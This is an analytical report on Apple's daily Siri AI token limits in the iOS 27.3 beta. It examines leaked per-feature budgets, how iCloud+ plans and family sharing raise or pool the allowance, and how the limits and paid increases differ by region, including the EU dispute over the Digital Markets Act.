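A label would reveal little beyond what Apple's servers already receive on the side that answers the questions. Apple wrote in 2024 that each request comes with limited information for sending it to the right model, and that systems outside the protected nodes can read this information. For an image request, this information has to show the server passing it on that the request is for an image.

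A blind signature hides each person among everyone who got tokens under the same key. A label makes that group smaller. Millions of people may use Siri tokens on a given day, but far fewer will use tokens for AFM Cloud Pro, the larger model in Shortcuts. If pdfu is right that free users get no AFM Cloud Pro tokens, sending one also reveals to the gateway that the sender has a paid plan, though not who they are.

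The Token Granting Service is the greater concern if, as pdfu reports, it can identify the user. Apple could then record that a particular customer fetched Siri tokens at seven every morning and image tokens after midnight. The record would show when the customer used the servers, for what kind of task and how much, to the nearest five calls, but it wouldn't contain any questions or pictures. There is no evidence that Apple keeps such a record, and it only needs to keep the totals until the next reset to enforce a daily limit.

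Apple could avoid collecting most of this by giving each device its full allowance in every category each morning. The requests for tokens would then look the same for someone who never used Siri AI and someone who used it all day. But Apple would issue many tokens that nobody uses, and devices that share an allowance would need a way to divide it in advance. Fetching tokens in small batches avoids both problems but gives Apple more information about people's habits.

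Devices that draw on the general pool, which according to Gizchina include those in the United Kingdom, may reveal less about how they are used. They would not need to specify a category when requesting tokens, so the Token Granting Service could count the tokens each owner used but not determine whether they were for Siri or for pictures.

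## How many requests does the free allowance cover?

Apple calls the free allowance for Siri AI "generous" but gives no number, and warns that its limits may vary with demand and other factors. Its usage terms also allow it to change any limit at any time and to restrict "unreasonable" use, which it may judge by the frequency and complexity of a person's requests. Someone who sends hundreds of automated requests could therefore face a restriction separate from the daily allowance.

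The only numbers come from people who have examined the test versions. If these numbers are right, a free user of iOS 27.3 can ask Siri AI about ten questions a day on each device. The previous version probably allowed about 160.

### The leaked figures

pdfu found code in the second beta that sets a separate daily budget of request tokens for each feature category. Gizchina and HardverFokusz.hu report the same amounts for a device without a paid increase, though only HardverFokusz.hu mentions AFM Cloud Pro.

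| Feature | Tokens per device per day | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 20 | About 10 questions, at two tokens each |
| Image Playground and AI photo edits | 10 | Up to 10 simple images or edits |
| AFM Cloud in Shortcuts | 5 | Up to 5 uses of the model |
| Third-party apps that use Apple's server model | 5 | Up to 5 calls, apparently across all apps |
| AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | 0 | Nothing |

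Apple has published an equivalent for only one of pdfu's figures, the zero. Its table of plans lists AFM Cloud Pro as unavailable to free users. Apple published that table nine days before pdfu's post, so the match adds little to pdfu's credibility.

It is also slightly unclear whether Shortcuts and third-party apps get five tokens each. Gizchina lists them separately, but HardverFokusz.hu mentions them together, and its wording could also mean that they share five.

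Either way, these allowances are small. Devices fetch tokens five at a time, so a free user's daily allowance for Shortcuts is a single batch. A shortcut that summarises a folder of 20 documents would need four days' worth of tokens. The image allowance is larger, but people often reject the first picture. Someone who tries five versions of a birthday card and then removes strangers from five holiday photos has used all ten tokens, even if each picture takes only one call.

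The budgets renew around midnight, so a person who runs out at noon waits about twelve hours. Unused tokens expire, so nobody can save them up during a quiet week for a day of travel, when they might need to look up more bookings and opening hours.

### What 20 tokens cover

The number of questions the allowance covers depends on how many calls each one needs. Twenty tokens cover 20 questions that take one call each, ten that take two (such as pdfu's search for an open bookshop), or six that take three.

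A light user might set two alarms, play some music and dictate a text message, none of which should use any tokens. The same person might also look for a shop that is still open, ask for a summary of a long note and ask why the Roman Republic fell. At two tokens each, these three requests use 6 of the 20 tokens, and the other 14 expire at midnight. This person could double their use of Siri AI without reaching the limit.

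The made-up example below shows what a heavy user's day might look like. It assumes that a question uses two tokens and a task with several steps uses three.

| Time | Request | Tokens | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Summarise the unread messages | 2 | 2 |
| 9:00 | Work out when to leave for a meeting and text a colleague | 3 | 5 |
| 10:30 | Ask a question about a long document, then two follow-up questions | 6 | 11 |
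| 12:30 | Find a café that is open | 2 | 13 |
| 14:00 | Add a summary of a note to an email draft | 3 | 16 |
| 15:30 | Plan the travel for a weekend trip | 3 | 19 |

By late afternoon, this person has one token left, which isn't enough for another search. They have made only eight requests, counting follow-up questions, and all were for the kind of ordinary task Apple advertises Siri AI for.

The allowance may cover less than this in the current beta. Marteklas (2026) reported in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy* that starting a new conversation with Siri uses at least one token even if the user sends nothing, though this may be a bug. If each new conversation uses one more token on top of those for the request, and the heavy user starts one for each row of the table, the total reaches 17 after the search for a café. The email draft at 14:00 would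 then need four tokens, but only three would be left. The light user would use nine tokens instead of six and still have plenty left.

Simon Balac, writing for Gizchina, similarly thought 20 tokens would probably be enough for people who mostly use Siri for alarms and music, but would feel restrictive to anyone who wanted the smarter assistant Apple had promised.

### Where the figure of 320 comes from

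According to Marteklas, the comparison of the new limit with an earlier one of 320 comes from a Reddit user who analysed system logs (a computer's records of its own activity) from the second beta of macOS 27.3, the corresponding Mac release. By this account, Apple cut two other budgets about as steeply.

| Feature | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3, second beta | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 94% |
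| Image Playground and photo edits | 120 | 10 | 92% |
| Cloud models in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96% |

The 27.3 figures are the same as pdfu's. If the Reddit user worked independently, two pieces of evidence now support the number 20, one from an iPhone's code and one from a Mac's logs. The logs would be the better evidence, because code can contain numbers that Apple never uses, while a log records what happened on a working computer. The finding about new conversations also suggests this person watched the allowance go down during use.

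But the two sources may not be independent. Kowalski (2026), in *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20*, attributed the numbers to one developer's reading of the second beta, so pdfu and the Reddit user could be the same person. Even if they are different people, the Reddit user could have read pdfu's post first and then looked for a 20 in the logs.

The reports also disagree about what the 320 refers to. Marteklas calls the old figure "queries" and the new one "units", while AppleInsider writes about queries and Kowalski about tokens. The choice of word doesn't seem to mean much, since Chawake (2026) described the new limit in tokens on 27 November, in *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day*, and in requests five days later.

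The two figures probably count the same thing. Apple was already issuing tokens before iOS 27.3 and had no simple way to tell which calls to its servers belonged to one question, so a limit on whole questions would have been hard to enforce. If the 320 did refer to whole questions, the real cut would be larger than it appears. At two tokens each, 320 questions would have taken 640 tokens, and a drop from 640 to 20 is a 97% reduction.

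There is separate evidence that Apple limited Siri AI before iOS 27.3. In a developer forum post listed on Apple's *Posts under Machine Learning & AI topic* page, a developer with three apps that use Private Cloud Compute reported repeatedly hitting a limit while testing them. Each time, Siri AI stopped working completely until the limit reset. The reason recorded in the developer's log was "deniedDueToUserDeviceRateLimit", and the problem began with the public release of iOS 27. This favours reading Apple's support document to mean that iOS 27.3 tightens an existing limit and that only the paid increase is new.

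The developer's experience is harder to explain if each feature has its own budget, since testing apps shouldn't have used up the Siri allowance. Perhaps the budgets weren't fully separate at the time, or the developer lives in a country where devices draw on a general pool.

Marteklas gives no earlier figure for third-party apps, but another developer measured one while macOS 27 was in testing. That developer made 501 requests in one sitting without trouble and hit a limit when the day's total reached 786, according to *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, the forum thread about unexplained refusals. If five tokens a day is right for iOS 27.3, third-party apps have lost about 99% of their earlier daily allowance.

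Some paying subscribers also lose requests. Marteklas gives the example of a person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac, who could make 960 calls a day under the old limit. On the 2-terabyte plan, that person now gets 140, with 20 for each device and 80 shared between them. Without a subscription, the total is 60. Only the most expensive plan, which provides 400 tokens a day, gives a single device more than the old free limit.

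Use won't necessarily fall by 94% just because the limit did. Few people asked Siri 160 questions a day, and the light user described above would notice no difference between 320 tokens and 20. The cut matters to people who use between 20 and 320 tokens a day, and probably only Apple knows how many of them there are.

### The Macworld test

Mahmoud Itani of Macworld found the new limit surprisingly easy to reach. According to iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his article, simple commands such as sending a message or asking for the weather were enough to reach it. He shared a 2-terabyte plan with his family and used Siri AI on an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices. Once he reached the limit, Siri switched to a less capable version that couldn't do complex tasks.

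iTouch.hu doesn't mention which beta he used, but it published its summary three days after Apple introduced the limits and well before the third beta. Itani was therefore almost certainly using the second beta, the version that pdfu examined.

Itani's result doesn't fit the leaked figures well. A 2-terabyte plan raises the allowance to up to five times the free one, which would be 100 tokens, or about 50 questions at two tokens each. His handful of light tasks is much closer to the ten questions a free user would get.

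Itani's family may have used up the shared part of the allowance, leaving him with the 20 tokens of his own device. But his relatives would probably have had to be running the beta too, since devices with iOS 27.2 still had the old limit. It seems more likely that Apple hadn't yet turned on the paid increase for everyone, because it had promised the increase from the release of 27.3 and Itani was using an unfinished version. He would then have had 20 tokens like everyone else, which is too few for seven requests at three tokens each.

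The tasks are also puzzling, because a simple text message shouldn't count toward the allowance. Itani's messages may have been more complicated than the summary suggests, with Siri looking something up or composing the text. Alternatively, starting a conversation may use some of the allowance even when the command is simple. In that case, 20 separate conversations would use up the free allowance even if each contained only a question about the weather.

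Itani's test is therefore better evidence that a low limit was in effect in mid-November than that the limit was 20. To check the number, someone without a subscription would have to use one device, repeat a request that uses a known amount of the allowance, and count how many times it worked.

### Should Apple publish the number?

Hackett complained that Apple's table "certainly doesn't help" anyone find out what the limits are. Balac, who was harsher, thought it fair to charge for heavy use because servers cost money, but unfair to hide the numbers, especially after Apple had marketed Siri AI as a headline feature of iOS 27.

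Apple's multiples are useful to people who have already reached the limit. Someone who regularly runs out in the middle of the afternoon can guess that twice the allowance would last until bedtime. People who haven't used Siri AI can't make this guess when choosing a plan or deciding whether to buy an iPhone for its assistant.

The best defence of Apple's not giving a number is that a limit that changes with demand can't be stated as one. In the forum thread about unexplained refusals, someone who appears to work for Apple similarly wrote "I wouldn't assume a fixed number", because server limits often depend on current capacity and the length of each request. The post was about requests from developers' apps, but those requests and Siri AI both run on Private Cloud Compute.

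This defence confuses two kinds of limit. A server can refuse requests because it is busy, and no company can announce in advance when that will happen. A daily allowance depends on how much one customer has used. In the same reply, the writer thought the developer's trouble probably came from the day's total of 786 requests, which is a measure of usage, not of how busy the servers were.

Apple's software also treats them separately. Another developer on Apple's forum checked the quota on an iPhone 16e immediately before sending a short sentence for translation. Usage was not close to the limit, but the request failed within about 0.14 seconds with a "rateLimited" error. The phone was in mainland China, so a regional restriction may have been the cause. Either way, the phone could be refused service before reaching its quota. Apple could therefore publish the daily quota and warn that requests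 may sometimes fail at busy times.

The leaked budgets look like settings that someone chose rather than the output of a system that recalculates the limit every hour, because they are round numbers and the larger ones for subscribers are exact multiples of them. An iPhone can also already notify an app that its user is approaching the limit, which is possible only if the limit is a definite number. The quota itself might still change with demand, in which case Apple could publish a minimum or show each user how much is left that day.

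A better argument for not publishing the number is that it would mislead people. Many customers would take "20 a day" to mean 20 questions and feel cheated when they ran out after ten. Apple could avoid this by giving examples of how much of the allowance typical requests use, as pdfu did with the bookshop, but it would have to update them whenever it changed how Siri carries out a task.

Apple also has a commercial reason not to publish the number. Customers notice when an advertised number goes down, and a cut from 320 to 20 would have been much harder to describe as "generous" if Apple had announced the 320. Apple can reasonably say that the number isn't final while iOS 27.3 is in testing, but withholding it will be harder to justify after the release, when people will be paying for multiples of it.

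## What does each iCloud+ plan add, and who shares it?

Apple's multiples of 2 to 20 describe how much a subscriber with one device can use. A household with many devices gains much less than these multiples suggest, because its devices appear to share the extra allowance from the paid plan.

### The plans

The multiples below come from Apple's table, as Hackett reproduced it. Velasco reported the US prices of the four larger plans, and MacDailyNews' *iCloud+ subscribers gain higher daily limits for Apple Intelligence features* gives the price of the smallest.

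| Plan | US price per month | Siri AI and selected other features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard Device Limit | No access |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard Device Limit | No access |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | Access |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

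Apple says the iCloud+ plans will keep their current prices, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). The higher Siri AI limits don't apply everywhere, and AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) noted that Apple gave no reason for the exceptions.

Apple applies the multiples to Siri AI and "select" Apple Intelligence features, so some features with daily limits may not get them. If the multiples apply to images and the smaller cloud model in Shortcuts, a 2 TB subscriber would have 50 image tokens a day instead of 10, and 25 for the model instead of 5. The shortcut that summarises a folder of 20 documents would then finish in one day instead of the four it would take a free user.

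In the AFM Cloud Pro column, "up to 5 times" probably means five times the 200 GB plan's allowance, since free users have no access to this model. If so, moving from 200 GB to 2 TB multiplies a person's AFM Cloud Pro allowance by five but their Siri AI allowance by only two and a half. The reports of pdfu's findings give no number for this model except the zero for free users, so its base allowance is unknown too.

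It is also unclear whether subscribers to Apple One, a bundle of Apple services such as music and television that includes iCloud+ storage, qualify for the higher Siri AI limits. In June, MacDailyNews wrote that they were "expected to qualify", which is a prediction and not a statement by Apple. Excluding them would be odd, since they already pay for iCloud+ through the bundle. But when Apple One launched in 2020, the cheapest version came with 50 GB, and if Apple treats that storage like the separate 50 GB plan, it doesn't raise the limits. Apple One customers can also buy a separate storage plan on top of the bundle, but Apple's table has no row for someone who has 2 TB from each.

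### What the extra tokens cost

If the free allowance is 20 tokens a day, as pdfu reported, Apple's multiples give a person with one device the following daily amounts. HardverFokusz.hu reports the same totals for the 200 GB, 2 TB and 12 TB plans.

| Plan | Siri AI tokens per day | Extra per day | Extra in 30 days | Extra per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | 40 | 20 | 600 | 201 |
| 2 TB | 100 | 80 | 2,400 | 240 |
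| 6 TB | 200 | 180 | 5,400 | 180 |
| 12 TB | 400 | 380 | 11,400 | 190 |

The 2 TB plan is the best value by this measure, and the 6 TB plan is the worst. Going from 2 TB to 6 TB triples the price and storage but only doubles the allowance, while going from 6 TB to 12 TB doubles all three.

On the 2 TB plan, the extra tokens cover about 1,200 questions a month at two tokens each, or 0.8 cents per question if the subscriber uses every token. Unused tokens expire at midnight, so someone who needs extra tokens on only five days a month can use at most 400 of them and would pay about 5 cents for each extra question.

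People who already have a plan need to know what the next step up would cost them:

| Upgrade | Added cost per month | Added tokens per day | Added tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB to 200 GB | $2 | 20 | 300 |
| 200 GB to 2 TB | $7 | 60 | 257 |
| 2 TB to 6 TB | $20 | 100 | 150 |
| 6 TB to 12 TB | $30 | 200 | 200 |

The smallest upgrade is the best deal, so the choice is easy for a 50 GB subscriber who keeps reaching the daily Siri AI limit. Mahmoud Itani of Macworld faced the worst deal when he reached the limit on a 2 TB plan. iTouch.hu pointed out that his next option was the 6 TB plan at $29.99.

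These calculations leave out the value of the storage, which is what most subscribers were originally paying for. The three largest plans cost about $5 per terabyte, while the 200 GB plan costs about $15 per terabyte. Someone who needs 2 TB for their photos anyway gets the extra Siri tokens at no additional cost. The larger plans also include AI features for home security cameras, such as video summaries. In September, Apple listed one camera for the 2 TB plan, two for 6 TB and five for 12 TB, and said these numbers could change.

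If the earlier limit used the same units, only the 12 TB plan exceeds the 320 a day that Kowalski and Chawake reported, and only for a person with a single device. Someone with an iPhone and a Mac could use 640 tokens a day under the earlier limit. On the 12 TB plan, which costs $59.99 a month, they would have 20 for each device and 380 to share, or 420 in total. That is about a third less than they used to get for free.

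### How devices and family members share the extra

Each device has its own free allowance. According to Gizchina, a device uses this allowance first and then draws on a pool that comes with the iCloud+ plan. All the devices on an account share the pool, as do the members of a Family Sharing group, which lets up to six people share Apple subscriptions. HardverFokusz.hu adds that family members get tokens from the pool on a first-come, first-served basis.

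The pool is the same size however many devices share it. Suppose a plan's multiple is m and the household has N devices. One device alone can use up to 20 × m tokens, of which 20 are its own, so the pool holds 20 × (m − 1). The household's total is therefore 20 × (N + m − 1). The table below gives this total, then its ratio to the household's free total.

| Plan | One device | Three devices | Six devices |
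|---|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 200 GB | 40 (2 times) | 80 (1.3 times) | 140 (1.2 times) |
| 2 TB | 100 (5 times) | 140 (2.3 times) | 200 (1.7 times) |
| 6 TB | 200 (10 times) | 240 (4 times) | 300 (2.5 times) |
| 12 TB | 400 (20 times) | 440 (7.3 times) | 500 (4.2 times) |

For a family with six devices, the 200 GB plan's "up to 2 times" raises the total allowance by about a sixth. The plan still helps if only one member uses Siri AI heavily, because that person can use the whole shared pool.

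A second device adds 20 tokens a day, the same as the 200 GB plan. Someone who already owns an iPad that supports Siri AI could switch to it when the iPhone's tokens run out, instead of paying $2.99 a month for the plan.

Devices take tokens from the pool in batches of five, so a few can go to waste. If an iPad takes a batch to answer one question that needs two tokens, the other three stay on the iPad, and according to HardverFokusz.hu, the owner can't move them to another device. This hardly matters with a pool of 380, but the 200 GB plan's pool of 20 contains only four batches. Four devices that each take a batch to answer one such question could empty it while using only eight tokens.

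### One family, three readings of the rules

Apple's table doesn't show how subscribers share the allowance, and "up to 5 times the Standard Device Limit" could mean at least three things. The 2 TB plan might add a shared pool of 80 tokens on top of each device's own 20. It might replace the separate allowances with one shared pool of 100. Or it might give every device 100 of its own.

Consider a family of four with six devices and a 2 TB plan. On a busy day, they would like to use these amounts:

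| Device | Tokens wanted | Beyond the free 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's iPhone | 60 | 40 |
| Mother's Mac | 40 | 20 |
| Daughter's iPhone | 50 | 30 |
| Father's iPhone | 25 | 5 |
| Son's iPhone | 15 | 0 |
| Family iPad | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 195 | 95 |

How well the plan serves them depends on the reading:

| Reading | Total available | Tokens the family goes without |
|---|---|---|
| No paid plan | 120 | 95 |
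| Shared extra of 80, plus 20 for each device | 200 | 15 |
| Single pool of 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 100 for each device | 600 | 0 |

The single pool makes no sense as a product. The family would pay $9.99 a month for 100 tokens, although its six devices would get 120 for free without a plan. On this day, paying would leave it no better off.

Apple's table on its own slightly favours 100 for each device, because Apple gives the increase as a multiple of a device's limit. The rest of the evidence favours a shared extra allowance. Velasco wrote on 17 November that family plans would have pooled usage. A day later, Gizchina described the order in which a device uses its own allowance and the pool. Both were summarising what Apple had just announced, and neither can have relied on pdfu's post, which appeared on 25 November. pdfu's findings, as HardverFokusz.hu reports them, agree with their account.

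The words "up to" also fit the idea that the extra allowance is shared, since a device could then reach five times its limit only if nobody else used any of the extra. This is weak evidence, because companies put "up to" before many numbers.

The figure of 80 is an inference. Apple promises no more than five times a device's limit, but if the pool held 100 tokens in addition to each device's 20, a single device could use 120, or six times its limit.

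With 80 extra tokens to share, the family is 15 short, and who misses out depends on the order of their requests. If the daughter plans a trip with Siri AI before lunch, her mother may find that Siri on the Mac no longer takes advanced requests that evening. Neither Gizchina nor HardverFokusz.hu mentions a way to reserve part of the pool for the person who pays for it. Families already share iCloud+ storage in much the same way, but one person can use up the token pool in a morning, while storage takes months to fill.

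That night, 20 of the family's free tokens expire, including 5 the son didn't need and 15 left on the iPad. Her mother could have finished her work on the iPad.

A family that runs short every day can buy more tokens in two ways. Moving everyone to the 6 TB plan costs another $20 a month and adds 100 tokens a day to the pool. Alternatively, the mother could get her own 2 TB plan for $9.99 a month, since Apple lets family members keep a separate plan instead of using the shared one. If each plan has its own pool, as the reports imply, she would get 80 extra tokens a day, enough for the 60 she needs, and the family's 80 would cover the 35 the others need.

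### Should people have to buy storage to get more Siri?

Apple hasn't announced a plan that covers only Siri AI, as Gizchina noted, so heavy users have to buy storage whether they need it or not. A commenter on the MacDailyNews article had nearly filled a 200 GB plan but considered the jump to 2 TB "a false value" because they would never fill the rest. They wanted to buy storage 100 GB at a time, though they thought AI benefits might eventually make the larger plan worth its price.

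A commenter on the MacRumors forum objected to the subscription and wanted Apple to let Macs run the advanced models locally, with a setting to choose between the cloud and the Mac they had already paid for. Most phones couldn't run these models, but a Mac with plenty of memory can run much larger models than a phone, so the request is reasonable for some owners.

Simon Balac of Gizchina disliked that Apple required an iCloud upgrade for the full version of Siri AI, and he doubted that the assistant was good enough to sell this way. Early reviewers of HomeView, Apple's new home display, had found that Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks.

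Millions of people already pay for 200 GB or more, and they get a higher limit than free users at no extra charge, instead of having to buy a separate AI subscription. MacDailyNews called the arrangement "a very good thing" for subscribers.

A 2 TB subscriber with one iPhone gets five times as many tokens as a free user of iOS 27.3, but less than a third of the reported limit that subscribers had in October under iOS 27.2. Apple's offer is still a benefit if the old limit was never going to last.

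Apple needs disks only for what people actually store, so an empty terabyte costs it very little. A Siri-only plan with the same allowance might therefore not be much cheaper than the 2 TB plan, which weakens the complaint about unwanted storage. At full use, the 2 TB plan already costs less than a cent per question.

The large gaps between plans are a better reason to complain. A person with one device who needs 120 tokens a day has to buy the plan that provides 200, which costs three times as much as the plan that provides 100. A small top-up would suit someone who runs out five times a month better than any of the plans. At the 2 TB plan's rate, the 400 extra tokens that person could use would cost $1.67.

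Subscribers can partly do this by changing plans, because iCloud+ is a monthly subscription. The phrase "or you upgrade" in the text Viticci quoted suggests that an upgrade takes effect the same day. Someone who expects to need more Siri requests for a month could move from 200 GB to 2 TB for $7 more and move back afterwards. But if their photo library grows past 200 GB in the meantime, they will have to delete or move files before they can return to the cheaper plan.

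## Where do the limits and the paid increases apply?

Where a person lives determines whether they can use Siri AI, how Apple divides their daily allowance, and whether an iCloud+ plan increases it. News coverage tends to merge these three questions. For example, people in Britain can use Siri AI but can't pay for more of it, while a search tag on Khan's article reads "Siri AI not available in EU UK iCloud+", which could give the impression that they don't have it at all.

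The table below combines what Apple has announced with pdfu's finding about separate budgets, which Apple hasn't confirmed.

| Place | Siri AI on iPhone | Siri AI on Mac | Separate budget for each category | Higher Siri AI limit with iCloud+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No, a general pool | No |
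| Brazil, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| European Union | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| China | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Languages and countries

Siri AI launched in English only. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported Apple's plan to add those five languages in October. They arrived with iOS 27.2 on 26 October, according to MacRumors (2026). The plan did not include German, Italian or Chinese.

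Siri AI requires a supported device and language setting, and the user's country can be a separate obstacle. A German speaker in Zurich can use Siri AI on an iPhone by switching the phone's language to English. A Spanish speaker in Madrid can't use it on an iPhone, even though Apple supports Spanish, because Spain is in the EU.

In September, iClarified reported that Siri AI would not launch in China. Unlike in the EU, Apple made no exception for Macs.

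### Why iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI

On 8 June, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the 27 EU countries would not get it with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that aims to stop the largest technology companies from locking out competitors. Macs and Vision Pro headsets there do get Siri AI, but Apple Watches don't because they need a paired iPhone that also has it. Apple doesn't sell HomeView in the EU, according to Schwuchow's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026).

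Macs are different because the EU applies the DMA's special duties for "gatekeeper" companies to Apple's phones but not to its computers or headset, according to GB News' *Apple scraps next-generation Siri release in EU*. Apple can therefore put Siri AI on a Mac without having to give competing assistants the same access.

Apple objects to how regulators interpret that duty. It says they would require it to open the iPhone to any other assistant as soon as Siri AI became available there. Another company's assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act inside other apps. Apple argues this is dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed letting other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce gradually over 18 months.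 The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, refused.

The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was Apple's alone, because "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Reuters' *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say* (2026) reports that the Commission had rejected a request to exempt Apple from its obligations for 18 months. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes Regnier as also saying that Apple had been unable to develop a way to connect other assistants while meeting EU privacy and security standards.

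Apple's gradual rollout and the Commission's exemption appear to cover the same 18 months. During that time, Siri AI could have done things on an iPhone that competing assistants couldn't yet do, which is the kind of head start the DMA is meant to prevent. The law doesn't ban Siri AI, as Regnier says, but Apple is right that it attaches a condition to the launch. They disagree about whether Apple could safely meet that condition from the first day.

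mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called Apple's explanation a pretext. It argued that Apple could leave out some functions in the EU, as Google does with its assistant Gemini, and suspected that Siri AI wasn't finished and lacked too many languages. Missing languages can't be the main reason, though. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, reported in early October that Macs sold in Europe already answered in French while iPhones remained locked. Mark Gurman saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission, according to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*. That would explain why Apple also withholds Siri AI from iPhone owners whose language is ready, but so would a real concern about security.

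The tone has improved since June. The EU described a summer call between Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as "a constructive exchange", according to Euronext. In October, Apple also used the word "constructive" in the fine print of a product announcement, which Schwuchow took as a small sign of hope. But Gurman's best case that month was a further delay of about five months, until roughly March 2027. On 8 December, Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026) reported that Siri AI was still unavailable. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive, said Apple wanted to offer it to everyone but would stick to its principles.

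### What the general pool means for users

According to pdfu, the separate budgets for Siri AI, images and the other categories are active in 16 regions. Gizchina names six of them, and HardverFokusz.hu adds Switzerland. Devices elsewhere, such as in the UK, draw tokens from a general pool, but neither site gives its size. In the passage Hackett quoted, Apple describes limits on each feature category and mentions no regional difference.

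Suppose, for illustration, that the pool holds 40 tokens a day, the sum of the leaked budgets for Siri AI (20), images (10), Shortcuts (5) and other companies' apps (5). Someone in London who never generates images or runs Shortcuts could then use all 40 on Siri AI, twice as many as a free user in New York could.

The disadvantage of a shared pool is that heavy use of one feature leaves less for the others. If the Londoner runs a shortcut that summarises 20 documents, only 20 tokens remain for everything else that day. The New Yorker's shortcut would stop after five documents, but all 20 Siri tokens would remain. If the pool held only 20 tokens, the Londoner's shortcut would finish, but Siri AI would not handle advanced requests until midnight.

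The general pool may be the older system. Before iOS 27.3, a developer who reached a limit while testing apps found that Siri AI stopped working too, as would happen if both used the same total. If Apple has so far turned on the new budgets in only 16 regions, British devices might still have a much larger allowance than American ones. Nobody has published a British figure that would settle this. pdfu's list comes from the second beta, so Apple may add regions in the final release of iOS 27.3 or later.

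### Where iCloud+ doesn't raise the limit

Apple's support document excludes Brazil, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the higher Siri AI limits. TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) gives this list and notes that Apple hasn't said whether the exclusion is permanent. The exclusion covers 30 countries, counting each EU member separately. The September version of Apple's document had no such list.

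Apple excludes both the UK and the EU, but other reports mention only part of this. AppleInsider's *Sunday Reboot* (2026) focused on the UK and accused Apple of pettiness, while conceding that Apple's reason was entirely unclear. HardverFokusz.hu mentioned only the EU.

Apple excludes the EU from the higher limits. Siri AI isn't available on iPhones there, but it works on Macs, whose owners could otherwise expect the increase. China doesn't need to be on the list of exclusions, because Apple offers no Siri AI there. Apple excluded Brazil and South Korea about three weeks after the update that was due to add Portuguese and Korean.

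Apple hasn't said why it chose these four markets. The Apple news site 9to5Mac suggested that the choice might be connected with Apple's disputes with regulators there, which TecStudio presented as a guess. The guess is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Japanese subscribers get the increase, even though Japan also has a law that requires Apple to open the iPhone to other companies' app stores. Apple might instead be worried about objections to the bundle itself, since it sells extra Siri use only together with storage. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

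It is also unclear what the exclusion covers. TecStudio says it applies to Siri AI, but the paid plans also raise the limits of "select" other features, so a British subscriber might still get a higher limit for images. That would be awkward with a general pool, because tokens added for images could also be used for Siri requests unless Apple kept them separate.

### Which country counts for someone who travels?

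It's unclear from the reports whether Apple decides eligibility by a person's current location or by the country of their Apple Account, so a British subscriber can't assume that the higher limit will apply on a trip to New York.

According to Khan, the reset time for travellers depends on the time zone of their account's region, not the place they are visiting. Someone with a Japanese account who visits New York in winter gets a new allowance at about 10 a.m. local time, when it is midnight in Tokyo. Family Sharing groups follow the time zone of the person who bought the plan, and people who aren't signed in get a new allowance after about 24 hours.

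Apple evidently uses the account's region for at least one part of the system. Using it for the paid increase too would make sense, since the subscription belongs to the account.

### One 2 TB plan in three countries

This example compares three people, one each in the US, the UK and Germany, who all have an iPhone, a Mac and a 2 TB plan that they don't share. The token figures assume that pdfu is right about the free allowance of 20 Siri AI tokens per device. The UK and German figures also assume that the same allowance applies there, which nobody has shown.

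| | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI on the iPhone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Siri AI on the Mac | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in German |
| How Apple divides the allowance | By category | General pool | Unknown |
| Increase for Siri AI from the plan | Up to 5 times per device | None | None |
| Siri AI tokens a day on both devices | 120 | 40, if the free allowance is the same | 20, if the free allowance is the same |
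| Higher limit for images | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The American has 20 tokens on each of two devices and 80 that either device can use, for a total of 120. At two tokens per question, that is enough for about 60 questions a day. If image features get the same multiple, this person also has 60 image tokens.

The British subscriber can use Siri AI on both devices, but the plan doesn't increase the daily allowance. On the assumed figures, the allowance is enough for 20 questions a day, the same as for someone with the same devices and no subscription. The real number could be higher or lower because the size of the general pool is unknown. Moving to the 12 TB plan wouldn't help, so a British user who runs out has to wait for the reset, switch to another device or use another company's assistant.

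The German subscriber has to set the Mac to English or another supported language to use Siri AI. The assumed allowance covers ten questions a day, and the subscriber can't continue on the iPhone after using them up. Some of Apple's other server features may still work on the iPhone, because Apple didn't name Image Playground or the photo-editing tools among the features it was withholding from the EU.

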